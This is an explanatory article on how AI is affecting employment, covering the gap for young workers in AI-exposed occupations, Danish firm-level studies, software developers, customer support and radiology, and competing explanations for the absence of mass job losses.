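In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement* that they saw no economy-wide job losses associated with AI. But they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed ones, up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

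The 19% measures how far these young people's employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen behind their employment in the others, not how many of them lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by 10% in the other three. For every 100 jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others, and 89 is 19% less than 110. So almost half of the gap comes from growth in jobs with little exposure to AI, such as home health care.

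The gap is also too small to show up in national employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample in November 2022. Even if all of them had been in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall would equal 1.4% of the jobs in the sample, and some of those who missed out on these jobs will have found other work.

Employers made this adjustment mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them, and base pay has changed little. The job losses are concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Employment is flat or growing where people mainly use AI to help with their own work. Young people have also lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in occupations that rely on knowledge learned through practice. This pattern is consistent with AI learning most easily from what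 people have written down.

### Whether AI caused the gap

The timing does not fit this explanation well. The American central bank began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, and ChatGPT was not capable of much that year. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites two papers that found hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the interest-rate rises but before ChatGPT. Remote work is another possible cause, because beginners learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, which makes them less attractive to hire.

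Brynjolfsson and his colleagues responded by adding more controls. With the broadest set, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* attributes the earlier decline mostly to other causes. The later date fits AI as a cause better than the original dates did, because far more people were using much better models by then. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

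However, the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) allow for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In November 2025, their paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* estimated a 16% decline after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Since they improved their data, such estimates have pointed the same way but depended more on how they set up the calculation. They call their findings descriptive and say the data can't show how much of the gap AI caused.

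Studies of recent graduates disagree, partly because they measure different things. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a national household survey for June to August 2026. It found no jump in graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

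*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, looks only at new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. It finds that their employment just after graduation was down by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. A study of unemployment would miss the loss to a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop. An average for all graduates can also hide a fall among those in the most exposed subjects.

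### Denmark

If AI is reducing employment, the effect should be larger at firms that use more of it. Denmark is a good place to check this, because researchers there can link surveys about AI to official records of jobs and pay.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied individual Danish workers and their employers. SIEPR reports that people who used AI reorganised their tasks and time, but their employment, hours and earnings did not change. Young Danes in exposed occupations have lost ground much as young Americans have, but according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. This seriously weakens the case that AI caused the decline. It isn't conclusive, because people can use a chatbot without encouragement, and employers who expect AI to replace beginners soon might hire fewer of them.

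Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), economists at the Danish central bank, reached a different result with other Danish data in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*. They identified firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its path in 2021 and 2022. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further below its earlier path than employment at similar firms without AI.

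At firms that adopted AI, employment in exposed occupations fell about 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. As in the ADP data, firms hired fewer people, the decline was sharper among young graduates, and wages didn't change. Only adopters with fewer than 100 full-time workers shrank, by about 15%. Larger adopters moved people out of exposed occupations but kept as many staff overall.

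This study's measure of adoption is better than most, but its trends rest on only two years of recovery from the pandemic. If firms that later adopted AI had grown unusually fast in those years, a return to normal growth would look like job losses due to AI. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline, because the same managers decide whether to buy AI and how many people to hire. The affected firms are also too small to change national employment. Exposed industries in Denmark did lose jobs, but adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the link between exposure and job losses.

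SIEPR describes a study in which firms' employment rose by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI. The firms were customers of Ramp, an American company that manages business expenses, and those that spent most on AI per worker drove the increase. Ramp's customers include an unusual number of technology firms, and firms that are already expanding have more money for new software, so the increase may be due more to the kinds of firms that buy AI than to AI itself.

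### Software developers and customer support

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so software should be one of the first fields where cheaper work creates or destroys jobs. Experiments cited by SIEPR found that a coding assistant sped up one programming task by 56%, and that the gain across three firms was 10% to 30%. If developers produce 25% more per hour, demand for software has to rise by at least 25% to keep all of them employed.

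So far they seem to want at least that much. Boston University's *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now* (2026) noted in February that software employment was at a record high. An economist whom Smith quotes says that in August developers' share of the American labour force was near its record high and rising steeply. SIEPR finds that employment in coding-heavy occupations has grown more slowly than before, but job advertisements for developers grew faster over the past year than those for other occupations.

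Bessen's model predicts this when the price elasticity of demand is above 1, but elastic demand may not be the reason. Many developers now work on AI itself, and investors pay for much of that work in the hope of future profits. These developers' jobs depend more on the investment boom than on customers buying more software because it got cheaper. Smith also points to new tasks, with developers spending less time writing code and more time deciding what to ask for, checking the result and fitting it into products.

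In the ADP data, employment has grown among older developers but fallen a lot among those aged 22 to 25 and a little in the next-youngest groups. One explanation is that companies want more software but use AI for the simple coding that beginners used to do. If so, elastic demand for a product does not always create jobs for everyone who used to make it. If companies hire few beginners for many years, they will eventually run short of experienced developers, unless AI can do that work by then.

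Pay within exposed occupations has hardly adjusted. However, the ADP figures cover only base pay, and software companies often pay much of their employees' income in bonuses and shares. The figures also leave out the lower earnings of graduates who wanted a developer's job and ended up in another sector.

People contact customer support, by contrast, when something has gone wrong, such as a parcel going missing, and answering calls more cheaply doesn't make those problems more common. The Economist's figures show that office jobs exposed to AI have fared differently from one another.

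| Occupation | Period | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | 2023 to 2025 | +11% |
| Market-research analysts | 2023 to 2025 | +6% |
| All occupations | 2023 to 2025 | about +2.5% |
| Customer-service workers | January 2023 to September 2026 | about −10% |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | January 2023 to September 2026 | about −15% |

A study summarised by SIEPR found that an AI assistant raised agents' productivity by 15% in one large call centre. If the number of calls stayed the same, the company would need about 13% fewer agents. The actual fall of 10% is close to this, but partly by coincidence, because many call centres have not adopted such tools, others have chatbots that handle some customers without an agent, and companies have been moving support work abroad for decades.

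Trattner (2026) recounts in *AI Didn't Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* that IKEA introduced a chatbot in 2021, and by the summer of 2026 it was handling nearly three-quarters of the customers who used it. The company kept its 8,500 call-centre workers and retrained them to handle the hard cases and to sell interior design over video. Their jobs survived because IKEA found something else for them to sell, not because customers had more questions. Trattner adds that the remaining support work is mostly cases the chatbot couldn't resolve.

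Customer-service employment in the ADP sample has grown among workers over about 30, which seems to conflict with the national decline. The sample includes only firms that survived the whole five years, so it would exclude any call centre that closed. This could make employment look stronger in the sample than in the occupation as a whole.

### Why there has been no mass job loss

In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because machines would read scans better than they could within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, and that hospitals are short of radiologists. One reason, according to the article, is that reading scans is only part of the job. A radiologist also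 checks the patient's history, decides how urgent the case is, explains the result and signs the report. The ageing population adds to demand.

The article takes this account of partial automation from *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who describe most jobs as bundles of tasks that someone has to do together. Besides which tasks AI can do, a forecast needs to account for whether an employer can separate those tasks from the rest of the job, what happens to the work that remains, whether new tasks appear, and who gains when the product becomes cheaper.

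Slow adoption could also explain the calm in the labour market. The article notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, but using a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around one. In the household survey that SIEPR cites, over 40% of employed people use AI at work. The Census Bureau finds that only about 20% of firms use it, and only 5% report any effect on their employment, split evenly between gains and losses. Companies bought personal computers throughout the 1980s, but the economic gains weren't visible until the late 1990s.

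AI may instead have already replaced a lot of work, while elastic demand created just as much elsewhere. If so, productivity growth should have accelerated, because the same number of people would be producing much more. Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that this acceleration had begun. According to Fortune, he cited a revision of American job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, which implied that fewer people than first estimated had produced the year's output. But his laboratory's tracker, using data up to May, shows no break in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. For now, this evidence fits slow adoption and partial automation better than huge job losses offset by rising demand.

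Despite the investment boom, the data-centre industries gained only 320,000 jobs relative to trend, by The Economist's count. In a country with about 160 million workers, that could offset modest job losses but not hide enormous ones.

More than one of these explanations could be true at once. The table shows what might distinguish them over the next few years.

| Explanation | What would support it |
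|---|---|
| Partial automation | Employment holds up in an occupation while some tasks still need people, then drops once AI can do the last of them |
| Slow adoption | Firms that reorganise around AI lose jobs first, and the losses spread as other firms follow |
| Elastic demand | Prices fall, sales grow faster than output per worker, and people get the extra work |
| Investment boom | Jobs in construction and AI development disappear when spending on data centres falls, even though people use AI as much as before |

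Researchers lack much of the data they would need to test whether demand is elastic. They would have to know the price and quantity of legal advice or software, not just the number of lawyers and developers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns that its exposure scores leave out how demand responds when AI makes a product cheaper. Bonin and colleagues also point out that firms without AI are no longer a fair comparison, because so many firms now use it.

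The share of income going to owners of capital is still rising. The Stanford tracker counts this as strong evidence of an economic transformation, but the share was rising long before ChatGPT, so the increase alone is weak evidence that AI is having an effect.

Even perfect data on the past four years could not show what will happen when machines can do whole jobs. In the simulations by Korinek and Suh, pay keeps rising until machines can do most tasks and then collapses, so a stable labour market now is consistent with both a good and a bad outcome. If a chatbot resolved 95% of customers' enquiries, twenty times as many enquiries would keep all the original support staff busy, but if it resolved every one, no increase in enquiries would give them any work.
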